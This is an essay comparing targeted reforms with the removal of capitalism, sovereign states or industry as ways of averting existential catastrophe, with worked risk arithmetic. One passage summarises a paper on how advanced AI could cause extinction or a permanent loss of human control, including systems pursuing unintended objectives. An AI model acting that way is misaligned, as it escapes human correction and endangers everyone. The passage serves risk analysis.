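# Averting Existential Catastrophe: Reforming Parts of Society or Removing Its Main Structures

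## What the dispute is about

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The dangers that writers discuss most include engineered pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. People who want to prevent such a catastrophe disagree about how much of society would have to change. Some would change the specific arrangements behind each danger, such as the rules for one weapon or one branch of research, and leave markets, states and industry in place. Others think that one of these structures keeps producing dangers and makes piecemeal reform fail, so it must be removed.

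Most estimates attribute existential risk mainly to human activity. There would be less to dispute if the main threats were natural, since economic and political systems do not cause asteroid impacts. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, cite a best guess of 0 to 0.05 per cent per century for extinction by natural hazards, against estimates of one in six and more than one in four for existential catastrophe over the coming century. They attribute the gap mainly to climate change, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and AI. Such figures rest heavily on subjective judgement, as Bostrom (2013) admits in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, but the gap is so wide that it would remain even if either number were badly wrong.

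### Existential catastrophe and existential risk

Bostrom's standard definition says that an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, refers more briefly to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorts the cases by which outcome is locked in, meaning nearly impossible to reverse: a world without people, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form.

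These definitions depend heavily on permanence. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) describes a case that would count even though people survive, because they are reduced to subsistence and advanced civilisation never returns. The permanence does not have to be certain. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown and still classes its arrival as an existential catastrophe, since most of the probability has moved from far better futures to far worse ones.

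Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe over a stated period. Writers also use the phrase for a hazard that contributes to that probability, as when they call nuclear war "an existential risk".

People disagree about what humanity "could become", and this disagreement directly affects the dispute. Bostrom treats permanent stagnation as a class of existential risk in which humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. By that definition, permanently ending industrial technology would be an existential catastrophe, however long and contentedly people lived afterwards. Cremer and Kemp object that few people would put a sustainable and equitable billion years without major new technology in the same class as extinction by nuclear war. *Existential Change*, a book chapter on climate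 risk, suggests naming what is under threat, using "extinction risk" for humanity and "collapse risk" for global industrial society. That seems better, because a definition should not decide the case for or against industry before anyone has argued it.

### Parts and large structures

A high-level structure is an arrangement that shapes many others. A subsystem, such as the safety code for one field of research, has its own function within a larger structure. Targeted reform changes the subsystem that produces or controls a given hazard and leaves the high-level structure in place. Structural removal ends the dominance of the high-level structure, with or without a planned replacement.

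The 1976 convention against hostile uses of environmental modification is a case of targeted reform, since it left sovereign states, their armies and their rivalries in place. The United States had tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and Cremer and Kemp judge that the convention seems to have curtailed further research. However, the technique was at an early stage, so the case is weaker evidence about weapons that armies already depend on. Targeted reform also assumes that people can change one part of society without the rest undoing the change. This is more plausible where the parts of a society interact only weakly, a property the economist Herbert Simon called near-decomposability.

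Four structures are candidates for removal. Capitalism leaves most decisions about production to private owners who compete in markets, where future people cannot buy or sell. The system of sovereign states has no higher authority that could reliably stop one country from endangering all the others, a problem central to Bostrom's later work on dangerous technology. Industrial technology gives people the means to destroy themselves, and its opponents doubt that anyone can keep its benefits without those means. Concentrated power, in a government, a company or a group of rich individuals, allows a few people to impose risks on everyone.

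### One danger at three levels

A pathogen made or altered in a laboratory could cause a pandemic if it escaped or someone released it. Some of the research at issue is called gain-of-function work, in which experimenters give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study them.

Under targeted reform, a government could license laboratories, demand stricter containment, or ban the most dangerous experiments, and the companies and ministries that pay for biology would otherwise carry on as before. Cremer and Kemp observe that scholars of existential risk who are unwilling to halt technology in other fields are often willing to do so in biology. One explanation is that a ban looks more feasible there, though they have yet to see a convincing argument for why it would be.

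A government could also leave the laboratory code alone and change how it weighs all rare or distant disasters. This is general institutional reform, in which a society changes how it makes decisions, and so handles many hazards better, without ending its large structures. One example is changing the discount rate, which officials use to shrink future benefits when they compare them with present costs. The philosopher Venkatesh (2025), in *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*, gives 1.7 per cent as the thirty-year average real return on long-term US government debt. He contrasts it with the 0.1 per cent that Nicholas Stern used in his 2007 report on climate change, a rate that allows only for the chance that society ends. Preventing $100 of harm a century from now justifies spending about $19 today at an annual rate of 1.7 per cent, and about $90 at 0.1 per cent. A finance ministry that moved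 from the higher rate to the lower would have more reason to pay for long-lived protection against epidemics, floods and much else, without any new rules about viruses.

Removing society's main structures would end the competition that drives the research. Venkatesh tells a story about a fictional version of Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose managers hold back a profitable technology because it could wipe out humanity. Capital moves to less ethical firms, and the chief executive loses the job. The successor, who also cares about the long term, deploys the technology, reasoning that a rival would probably do so anyway. The same logic applies to biotechnology companies and, in military rivalry, to states. Cremer and Kemp report, with some doubts, the view that any technology offering a strong strategic advantage will almost certainly get built.

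Which structure would have to be removed depends on which kind of competition matters. Public control of biotechnology, which Venkatesh mentions, would take private firms out of the research but leave military rivalry untouched. Ending the independence of states might remove the military rivalry but leave the firms in place. Neither change would stop an experiment that a publicly funded scientist runs out of curiosity, or in the honest belief that it will help prevent an epidemic. So anyone who proposes removing a main structure of society needs evidence about who pays for the dangerous work and why, which a laboratory inspector can mostly do without.

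### Depth, pace and violence

A change to society can be deep, fast or violent without being all three. The word "revolution" suggests all three, and people arguing about large structures often fail to distinguish them. A ministry can forbid a class of experiments overnight, which is fast but shallow. An air strike on a single weapons laboratory is violent but also shallow. If worker-owned firms spread over several generations until private owners controlled only a minor part of the economy, the change would be deep but slow, and perhaps entirely peaceful.

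Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, separate two of these dimensions by classifying institutional reforms as more targeted or more broad and, independently, as more urgent or more patient. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, in *Logics of Emancipatory Transformation*, set out three routes beyond capitalism that differ mainly in method. Ruptural strategies break with the existing order, and degrowth.info gives the Russian Revolution as Wright's example. In a passage that the P2P Foundation reposted, a ruptural strategy ends in a frontal attack on the state, whereas an interstitial one builds new institutions outside the state and avoids confronting it as far as possible. Symbiotic strategies treat the state as an arena of struggle. All three could in principle produce equally deep change.

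Much of the evidence bears on only one of these dimensions. The bloodshed of a revolution is evidence against violent overthrow, and perhaps against haste, but it is much weaker evidence against replacing the same structure over a century. However, if the danger is greatest in the next few decades, a slow replacement may come after the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, so its supporters would also need targeted reforms in the meantime.

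### Keeping and removing as matters of degree

Venkatesh defines capitalism as the structure in which private owners, or people acting for them, make most decisions about production by virtue of what they own, under the pressure of market competition. Economies fit that definition to different degrees, and every real one mixes private firms with things like state schools and public roads.

Proposals to change capitalism differ in degree. A tax on greenhouse gases leaves owners in charge but changes the prices they face. If the state runs its own programme to reduce catastrophic risks, it makes some production decisions itself. It could go further and bring arms, biotechnology, the nuclear sector and AI under public control, while shops, farms and most factories stayed private. Capitalism would still predominate, so Venkatesh distinguishes weak anticapitalism, which reduces capitalism's extent,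 from strong anticapitalism, which ends its predominance.

A supporter of targeted reform and a weak anticapitalist could thus vote for the same bill to nationalise high-risk biology. They would disagree, if at all, about what should come next. The other structures can also be removed in part. A state that lets foreign inspectors into its weapons laboratories has given up some independence but is still a state, and a society could abandon certain industrial techniques while keeping the rest. "Keeping" and "removing" describe the proposals at either extreme well enough, but for those in between it is more informative to say which decisions would pass to someone else.

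It also matters which feature of a structure causes the harm. Venkatesh expects capitalists to resist reform because they form a powerful class. He allows that a capitalist economy without such a class may be conceivable, such as the philosopher John Rawls's "property-owning democracy", in which ownership would be widespread. He does not think this seriously limits his argument, since capitalism has so far always produced class societies. But if such an economy is possible, people could remove the concentration of wealth and keep the market.

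### What an argument for removal has to show

To recommend removing a structure as a way of averting existential catastrophe, one has to defend four claims:

1. The structure causes much of the existential risk.
2. Targeted reform cannot cut that risk enough while the structure stands.
3. A safer replacement exists.
4. The gain in safety exceeds the transition risk, meaning the danger that the process of replacement adds, whether or not it succeeds.

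A defender of targeted reform has to reject only one of the four claims. This is an advantage because someone who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only about a 41 per cent chance.

People dispute different parts of the argument. *Ethics of the Far Future* challenges the claim about causes. It disputes the view that capitalism rules out the options best for the far future by systematically neglecting the interests of future people, and concludes that those who put the far future first need not adopt anti-capitalism. Others may accept that a structure is dangerous but point to reforms that worked anyway. Venkatesh himself cites child labour laws and environmental regulation as measures that states introduced despite the power of capitalists, and he says only that reforms for the sake of future people will be "difficult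 to impose and maintain", not that they are impossible. The degree of difficulty matters because there is no agreement on what counts as "enough" in the second claim.

Even a reader who accepts everything so far may still doubt that a safer replacement exists. Elected politicians answer to present voters and may neglect future people much as company managers do, an objection Venkatesh discusses at length. If no replacement is planned, the claim that removal would make society safer is harder to defend, because it must hold for whatever arrangement emerges afterwards.

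Cremer and Kemp argue that every attempt to mitigate a risk creates a risk of its own, and transition risk is one example. To use invented numbers, suppose the best targeted reforms would leave a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe over a century, and a replacement structure would leave 4 per cent. Removal then lowers the total risk only if the transition carries less than about a 6 per cent chance of existential catastrophe. If the attempt has only an even chance of success, and failure puts society back where it was, the limit falls to about 3 per cent. These calculations leave out wars and famines from which humanity recovers, which are also reasons against a dangerous transition.

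Denying one of the claims does not show that targeted reform is adequate, since the reforms might fail and the replacement might still be worse. It also does not answer people who want to end capitalism because they think it unjust. But the argument from existential risk has a lot to show, and Venkatesh argues for only part of it. He argues that capitalism does the damage, that its predominance obstructs reform and that other systems could do better. He does not estimate the transition risk, and he concedes that replacing capitalism may be so hard that more moderate policy changes would be a better use of effort.

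## The case for targeted reform

Defenders of targeted reform argue that nobody understands a whole society well enough to redesign it, but that people can make one part safer without understanding the rest. This argument, which does not depend on the weaknesses of the case for removal, comes from the philosophy of science and the study of public administration. Writers on existential risk later reached similar conclusions, partly through different reasoning.

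### Learning from small changes

The philosopher Karl Popper made the case for targeted reform in *The Poverty of Historicism* and *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, which he wrote around the time of the Second World War. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he was attacking historicism, the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end. He argued that nobody can forecast the general course of a society, because what people know affects how they act, and nobody can know today what people will discover later. The same reasoning counts against a blueprint for a whole society, because its designers would have to predict how people would live under it for decades.

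Popper's alternative was piecemeal social engineering. Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* quotes his description of the piecemeal engineer, who may hold ideals about society as a whole but pursues them through "small adjustments and re-adjustments which can continually be improved upon". The engineer compares the results he expected with those he got, and avoids reforms so complex that he could no longer tell causes from effects.

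Suppose a government makes every laboratory that alters viruses report its accidents, and makes half of them add a second layer of containment. If accidents fall only in that half, the extra containment probably caused the drop. If they rise there, perhaps because the new equipment is awkward to use, the government can withdraw the rule within a year. Now suppose it nationalises the biotechnology industry, abolishes patents, replaces the research grant system and rewrites the containment code all at once. Accidents might fall just as much, but officials could not tell which change was responsible, or whether one had made things worse while the others made up for it. Reversing the changes would also be hard, because firms would have closed and their staff would have found other work.

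Popper also made a political argument: remaking a whole society causes many people trouble for a long time, so the planners get used to ignoring complaints, including those that would have revealed their mistakes. He advised reformers to fight the most urgent evils instead of pursuing the greatest good, partly because people agree more readily about evils. This advice suits existential catastrophe. A socialist and a free-market liberal can both want to keep smallpox away from terrorists without agreeing on how to run an economy, but the liberal would reject a plan to end capitalism.

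This shows only that people can find out whether small reforms work, and that they can do so only if there are enough events to count. Laboratory accidents are common enough to test reforms this way, but nuclear wars are too rare.

### The limits of comprehensive planning

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar view by looking at what officials can do. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an administrator making policy on inflation. A fully rational administrator would list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one was worth giving up for another. He would then compare every possible policy, from abolishing all prices and markets to abolishing all public controls, and pick the one that best served those values.

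Lindblom argued that people can follow this method only for very simple problems. The number of options alone is a serious obstacle. Ten policy instruments with three settings each give 59,049 combinations, and the administrator would have to judge each one against every value. If he considers only changes to a single instrument, he has twenty options.

According to Lindblom, administrators in practice choose a modest goal, such as keeping prices level, and compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. They also work out their values while comparing them. An official may not know how much secrecy in biology she would accept for safety until she has to decide whether a particular paper should be published.

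Such officials might overlook something important. Lindblom's answer, as *Assessing incrementalism* describes it, was that every important interest has a "watchdog". If one agency neglects an interest, another agency or a pressure group will defend it, and bargaining among them takes in more of society's values than any single planner could. This is plausible for farmers or pensioners, but much less so for existential risk, because most of the people with something to lose are not yet born. A society could appoint someone to speak for them, but that would be a general institutional reform. Without it, muddling through will tend to neglect existential risks.

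### When there may be no second trial

Popper's method also depends on surviving one's mistakes. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, observed that people learned by trial and error to cope with dangerous animals, epidemics, industrial accidents and wars. They cannot learn this way from an existential catastrophe, so he rejected the reactive approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience. He wanted people to anticipate new threats and to accept the moral and economic sacrifices of acting early.

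This is a serious problem for anyone who applies Popper's argument unchanged. The best answer is that people can often test a safeguard on smaller disasters. Bostrom himself thinks the measures that contain ordinary epidemics, such as disease monitoring, stockpiles of antidotes and rehearsed quarantines, would also reduce the existential risk from pandemics. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the evidence on possible causes of extinction, similarly concludes that a civilisation that deals well with lesser catastrophes will be better placed to meet an extinction-level threat. But success against smaller disasters is only partial evidence that a safeguard would work against larger ones. A monitoring system that catches influenza might miss a pathogen designed to spread for weeks before causing symptoms.

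Some hazards have no smaller version that reformers could learn from first. Bostrom's example is a microscopic robot that copies itself in the wild, where a single release could cause an existential catastrophe. Reformers would then have to rely on theory and foresight, losing much of the advantage Popper claimed for them. However, the same objection applies at least as strongly to replacing a whole society. If the new order handled dangerous technology badly, its founders might not get a second chance either, and they would have changed far more things that could go wrong.

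### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom doubted that banning whatever is dangerous, the obvious targeted reform, would be enough. He thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. Governments have largely kept the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and a ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for those, but not for something that could end the world after a single breach.

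Nick Bostrom argued that people can affect how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, a policy he called differential technological development. In biology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, while delaying biological weapons and the means of spreading them. Ray Kurzweil's similar idea of "fine-grained relinquishment" would give up particular dangerous applications and keep the rest of a field.

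A hypothetical example shows why the order in which technologies arrive matters. Suppose a method for making a dangerous virus will become widely available in ten years, and a good defence will be ready ten years after that. If each unprotected year carries a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total risk over the gap is about 4.9 per cent. Delaying the method by four years and bringing the defence forward by four would shorten the gap to two years and cut the risk to about 1 per cent, even though both technologies would still arrive.

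Competition affects the two halves of the policy differently. A company or country that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, as in Venkatesh's story about Alphabet. But a government can pay for vaccines and sensors whatever its rivals do, and they have little reason to object. The protective half therefore looks more robust as long as markets and states remain as they are. It is less useful, though, where attack is much easier than defence, as Bostrom expected it to be with self-copying robots.

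Sorting technologies into dangerous and protective ones can be difficult. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. They produced a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated animals and half of the vaccinated ones, and the work was soon published openly. The researchers had not set out to make a weapon, so a rule against weapons research would not have stopped them. Bostrom classes work as neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, but people may not know which it helps more until they have done the work.

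Bostrom would allow powerful states to use force, as a last resort, against a country that refused to regulate a technology that could destroy everyone. For the longer term, he favoured an integrated international security system over national strength. Both ideas preserve states but reduce their independence, so his programme is a borderline case of targeted reform.

### Three chances to stop a disaster

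People can also make a hazard less deadly without controlling the technology behind it. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the defences into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from wiping out humanity, either directly or because the survivors eventually die out.

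For a given hazard over a given period, they write the chance of extinction as

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that the hazard gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then gets past response and becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. The formula covers extinction only, so it leaves out other existential catastrophes, such as a permanent tyranny.

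These figures are invented:

| Case | *c* | *g* | *e* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Prevention failures halved | 5% | 20% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Response failures halved | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Resilience failures halved | 10% | 20% | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| All three halved | 5% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.0125% |

Halving any one factor halves the product, and halving all three divides it by eight. A cut of one percentage point has a larger effect when the factor is smaller. At the starting values, a one-point cut lowers *p* by a twentieth if it comes from *g*, a tenth if it comes from *c*, and a fifth if it comes from *e*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which factor a given budget can halve the most times.

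A factor close to 100 per cent is usually a poor target for spending. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe is global almost immediately, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids beforehand and securing food for afterwards. Where every layer has a reasonable chance of working, a large budget should cover all three, because the cheap improvements in each run out. Suppose the first halving of any factor costs $1 billion and the second costs another $4 billion. Spending $1 billion on each layer divides the risk by eight, while spending all $3 billion on one layer only halves it. A total budget of $1 billion would pay for a halving in only one layer.

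Targeted reforms can reduce the risk from a laboratory pathogen without changing society's main structures. To prevent a leak, a government can require laboratories to follow safer routines, carry insurance so that they bear the expected cost of accidents, or give up an accident-prone technique. If a leak happens, early detection matters a great deal because an epidemic grows exponentially, and health services respond faster if they already have staff and plans. As a last defence, isolated and self-sufficient refuges might keep some people alive, though they may add little because remote peoples and submarine crews are already isolated.

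Many targeted reforms, including laboratory inspection, work without a theory of why people do dangerous research. A hospital's reserve of protective gear is useful whether a virus escaped from a company, an army or a university. This is probably the best argument for targeted reform, because people disagree far more about deep causes than about the value of early detection.

Building a single resilient refuge would not be enough. *No Place to Hide?* compares how well different places would withstand seven hazards, including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, large cyberattacks and pandemics, and finds none that would withstand them all. Australia does best overall, but it would depend on continued international cooperation and trade. Isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralisation all help, but many of these advantages conflict with one another. The layers can also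 conflict. For example, travel restrictions that slow a pandemic may also slow research on a treatment.

### Programmes for separate hazards

Ord's programme is the best-known attempt to turn this approach into a list of actions. He estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 10 from AI that is not aligned with human aims, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. If those figures are right, halving the risk from engineered pandemics would reduce total risk about seventeen times as much as eliminating the direct risk from nuclear war. The figures are Ord's judgements, so the ratio is only a rough guide to priorities.

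In *The Precipice*, Ord makes recommendations for each hazard. For pandemics, he would raise the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, from $1.4 million to $80 million a year and let its staff investigate suspected breaches. He would also have all orders for synthetic DNA screened for dangerous pathogens. For nuclear war, he would take American land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert, so that a false alarm is less likely to start a war. For climate change, he wants more research on clean energy. For AI, he wants technical work on making systems pursue the aims people intend, and international cooperation on safety.

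A government could adopt almost all of this next year without altering property or sovereignty. Some of it is also very cheap, since $80 million is a small sum for any large state, let alone for all the treaty's members together. But Ord also wants people to explore new international institutions for reducing existential risk, including revolutionary ones.

A single hazard may need several reform programmes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes ways advanced AI could contribute to extinction, irreversible collapse or a permanent loss of human control. A system might pursue objectives its designers did not intend, or people might deliberately use one to do harm. An organisation might deploy a system carelessly because nobody was clearly responsible for it, or competitors might rush into unsafe deployment. People might also hand over so many decisions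 that they gradually lose the means to take them back.

These pathways need different safeguards. Testing a system for unintended objectives does little against misuse, because people can misuse a system that works exactly as its designers intended. Restricting access helps against misuse, while reducing the danger from competition requires some agreement among the competitors. To stop a gradual loss of control, people would have to keep institutions that can reverse the delegation. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities, and their framework organises questions more than it provides evidence that the safeguards would work. They also warn that blocking one pathway does not settle the overall risk, because other routes may stay open and several safeguards may share a weakness.

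### When one cause weakens every layer

That shared weakness is a serious problem for defence in depth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call conditions that weaken many defences "risk factors", and give bad global governance and regional wars as examples. A small-scale example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted extra flights there, and the airport became too congested to keep taxiing planes off the take-off runway.

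Suppose the averages are still 10, 20 and 5 per cent, but all three depend on relations between the great powers. There is a one in five chance that the powers are hostile throughout the period. If they are, governments hide outbreaks, refuse to share vaccines and stop trading food. Each factor is three times its average, so the chance of extinction is 30% × 60% × 15%, or 2.7 per cent. If the powers cooperate, each factor is half its average and the chance is 0.0125 per cent. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives about 0.55 per cent, more than five times the 0.1 per cent that comes from multiplying the averages.

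The formula still holds if people put the right numbers into it. *g* is the chance that response fails *given* that prevention has already failed. Prevention fails mostly when the powers are hostile, so the correct value here is 40 per cent instead of 20. By the same reasoning, *e* is nearly 14 per cent instead of 5. Someone who judged each layer by how well it works on average would be far too optimistic.

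In this example, cutting the chance of hostility from one in five to one in ten does about as much good as halving the failures in any one layer. Ending hostility would cut the risk by a factor of 44. People who want to remove capitalism or sovereign states can use the same arithmetic, because they think those structures are the shared cause. But hostility between two powers is much narrower than the system of states, and diplomacy has sometimes reduced it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether extra effort does most good against particular risks, groups of risks or underlying risk factors.

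### Small steps on a bad path

Small improvements can also leave a society stuck. If every arrangement close to the present one is worse, a government that accepts only visible improvements will keep what it has, even when a very different arrangement would be much better. This objection is strongest when reforms work only in combination. If one country restricts dangerous research alone, the work may move abroad, and an international agreement without domestic inspections may achieve nothing. Tested separately, both reforms would look like failures, so a careful follower of Popper might reject them even though they would have worked together.

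Marxists also reject the claim that people know too little to attempt more than targeted reform. Novack, in *Understanding History*, says that history has regularities that people can discover and use to foresee and shape the future. He sees Popper's doubts as part of an attempt to deny that Marxism is scientific. Even if he is right about the regularities, they would have to be quite specific to help here. People could not use a law that capitalism will give way to socialism to predict whether a socialist government would run safer laboratories.

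One reply from incrementalists is that small steps add up. Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* notes the common complaint that incremental policymaking is slow, but Lindblom argued in a later article that a quick series of small changes can transform the status quo sooner than an occasional large one, partly because each step meets less resistance. For example, a state that cut its remaining warheads by a tenth each year would have about 12 per cent of its original stock left after twenty years.

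The other reply is that piecemeal reform may still lead to large changes, because "piecemeal" describes only the method. Popper allowed that it could include constitutional reform, and that a series of reforms towards more equal incomes might eventually change a society's class structure. Knowt's *Popper 1944*, a set of study notes on *The Poverty of Historicism*, lists distributing power as one of the ends that piecemeal engineers may pursue. They can also try two or three reforms at once, provided they can still tell what caused the result.

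These replies answer fairly well the charge that small steps achieve nothing. They offer less support for keeping society's main structures, because a long enough series of small steps could end the predominance of private ownership as thoroughly as a revolution would. An incrementalist who wants to avoid that outcome still has to argue that capitalism is safe enough to keep.

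## The case for replacing capitalism

Venkatesh thinks capitalism is not safe enough to keep as it is. He objects that it is inefficient, whereas critics usually object that it exploits workers or makes societies unequal. He argues that private owners under competition will spend too little on humanity's survival and will then obstruct governments that try to correct this. Defenders of targeted reform can accept the first claim, since most of them already agree that markets fail, but they have more reason to reject the second.

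The argument's only premise about the future is that effects on distant generations should count when we compare economic systems. It does not depend on those generations mattering more than anything else. Venkatesh also thinks an economic system is more likely to have lasting effects than any one person's choices, which may make no difference after a few centuries.

### Why markets undersupply survival

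An externality is an effect on other people that prices do not reflect. A firm that burns coal pays for the fuel and its transport, but not for the damage the emissions do. Neighbours who breathe the smoke can at least complain, sue or vote, but people born in 2300 cannot do any of this today, or pay the firm to use something cleaner.

Markets can sometimes take future preferences into account. Venkatesh discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which a forester chooses between planting oaks and redwoods that nobody will fell for centuries. She expects to sell the forest to someone who will later resell it, and each buyer pays according to what the next one is likely to offer. The tastes of the people who finally buy the timber therefore influence what she plants. But this works only if the chain of sales never breaks, and a war, an expropriation or the abolition of money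 could break it. If the chance of a break is 2 per cent per decade, the chain has about an 82 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 13 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

The chain also helps only with things that someone can own and sell. Humanity's survival is a public good because everyone benefits whether or not they paid, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. In another story, the fictional Alphabet has a technology that would make extinction less likely. Suppose it costs $1 billion to deploy, and each of the world's 8 billion people values the extra safety at $10. The total benefit is $80 billion, but if Alphabet has 2 million shareholders, their share is only $20 million. Everyone else would do better to let others pay, so a company that cares only about its shareholders doesn't deploy the technology.

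### Why investors discount more than a planner would

Owners also give less weight to later benefits. At the 1.7 per cent bond rate that Venkatesh cites, $100 in a century is worth about $19 today, compared with about $90 at the Stern review's 0.1 per cent. If the $100 comes in a thousand years, it is worth about $37 today at the lower rate and about a two-thousandth of a cent at the higher one.

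This is partly because investors have more ways to lose a future benefit than society does. Human extinction would end capital markets, but so would a revolution or a peaceful change of economic system, after which people would still be alive to enjoy the benefit. Investors cannot avoid this risk by spreading their money across companies. The more likely the end of capitalism looks, the less reason investors have to plan for the distant future, which is awkward for anticapitalists. Company managers are likely to discount the future even more than investors do, because their own firm may fail, they will retire, and shareholders often reward them for quick results.

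However, the gap between $19 and $90 overstates the neglect. *Ethics of the Far Future* sets out the formula that economists commonly use for the discount rate:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *δ* is the rate at which people discount future wellbeing just for being in the future, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If *δ* is 0.1 per cent, consumption grows by 1.6 per cent a year and *η* is 1, then *r* is 1.7 per cent. A planner who discounted wellbeing at only 0.1 per cent, and so cared almost equally about every generation, would still discount money at 1.7 per cent, the same rate as the bond market, because she expected future people to be richer.

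This weakens the numerical comparison more than the argument behind it. Investors still face the extra risk that capital markets will end. The growth term is also no reason to care less about extinction, because it applies only if future people are alive to enjoy the growth.

### Why owners would obstruct reform

In theory, governments could correct much of this while capitalism stayed dominant. They could tax emissions, take over dangerous industries, subsidise research on catastrophic risks, require company directors to pursue long-term goals, or reward investors for holding shares longer. Venkatesh observes that governments do little of this now, and he expects that to continue while capitalists are a powerful class. His case for replacing capitalism depends mainly on this prediction.

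Capitalists tend to want less tax and regulation than the average voter. They can push for this by lobbying officials, funding election campaigns, withholding investment or, in extreme cases, paying for a coup. They also own much of the media and influence universities. Venkatesh cites a study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that US policy matches the preferences of the wealthiest citizens and business groups much more closely than those of average citizens. He adds that inequality may make societies worse at providing public goods, as Andreas Schmidt and Daan Juijn argue.

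Governments have overruled owners before, but usually under pressure from another group. Workers could strike for safer factories, and voters could punish a party that let a river become badly polluted. Future people cannot strike, march or vote, so Venkatesh expects them to lose when their interests conflict with those of capitalists.

This argument seems to give good reason to expect resistance to safeguards that threaten large profits, but little reason to expect it to others. The costs of a heavy carbon tax fall on firms with both the money and the motive to fight it, though even then owners may disagree, since a company that makes wind turbines gains from the tax. But few companies lose money when a government tracks asteroids or tests sewage for new viruses, and extinction would kill shareholders too. The evidence on political influence is also largely American.

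Venkatesh does not trust capitalists to solve the problem, although some care about the distant future and a few have given large sums to reduce existential risk. He points to Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent funder of such causes who was convicted of fraud. More importantly, competition can hurt even a sincere owner, as it hurt the chief executive in his story who held back a dangerous technology.

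He gives a real parallel from banking. Chuck Prince, who ran Citigroup, at first kept the bank out of the boom in securities backed by American mortgages, and its profits fell behind its rivals'. From 2005 Prince expanded that business despite his reservations. He later explained, "as long as the music is playing, you got to get up and dance".

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar problem in a formal model. Firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities, divide their resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms spend more on speed and the result is more dangerous. Once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though each would expect to be worse off if it built AGI.

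But the model's remedies do not require ending capitalism. Merging firms, limiting their resources, helping them make binding commitments or adding a cautious public competitor can each help in some conditions. The model therefore supports the story about Alphabet but casts doubt on the conclusion Venkatesh draws from it. He could reply that firms would resist these remedies too.

That reply creates a problem for his own proposal, because a class strong enough to block a carbon tax will presumably fight much harder against losing its dominance. *Ethics of the Far Future* similarly argues that reforms within capitalism are at least as feasible as dismantling it. The best defence of replacement is that a reform leaves its opponents in place to attack it every year. A safeguard with a 5 per cent yearly chance of repeal has only about an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. Replacement might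 need to succeed only once, but this helps only if no new group with similar interests takes the owners' place.

### Less capitalism or a different system

Venkatesh is more confident in the weaker claim, that society should have less capitalism, than in the stronger one, that capitalism should no longer be predominant. The weaker claim follows from the market failures alone, because any good correction for them, even a carbon tax, gives owners less control over production. By this standard, most economists would count as weak anticapitalists.

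The stronger conclusion also requires that owners would block the corrections and that some other system would do better. Venkatesh does not design such a system, but he gives reasons to think one exists. States already provide schools and roads and pay for research whose returns would come too late for private investors, and volunteers write Wikipedia.

These examples all come from mainly capitalist countries, so they are better evidence for a mixed economy than for a new system. His argument about altruism better supports replacing capitalism. Many voters care at least a little about future generations and can vote accordingly without going bankrupt, whereas a company that acts on the same concern may lose its market to a rival. If people become more altruistic over time, a democratically run economy could also change with them more freely.

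Elected politicians face competition too, since a minister who raises taxes to protect people in 2300 may lose office. Venkatesh accepts that voters can be as short-sighted and selfish as capitalists, and claims only that democracy gives people more room to act altruistically. He does not try to measure how much more, which is an empirical question. He also concedes that theory and history give more support to capitalism as a supplier of private goods, and that other systems may have flaws that make them a bad choice.

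### Making companies more patient

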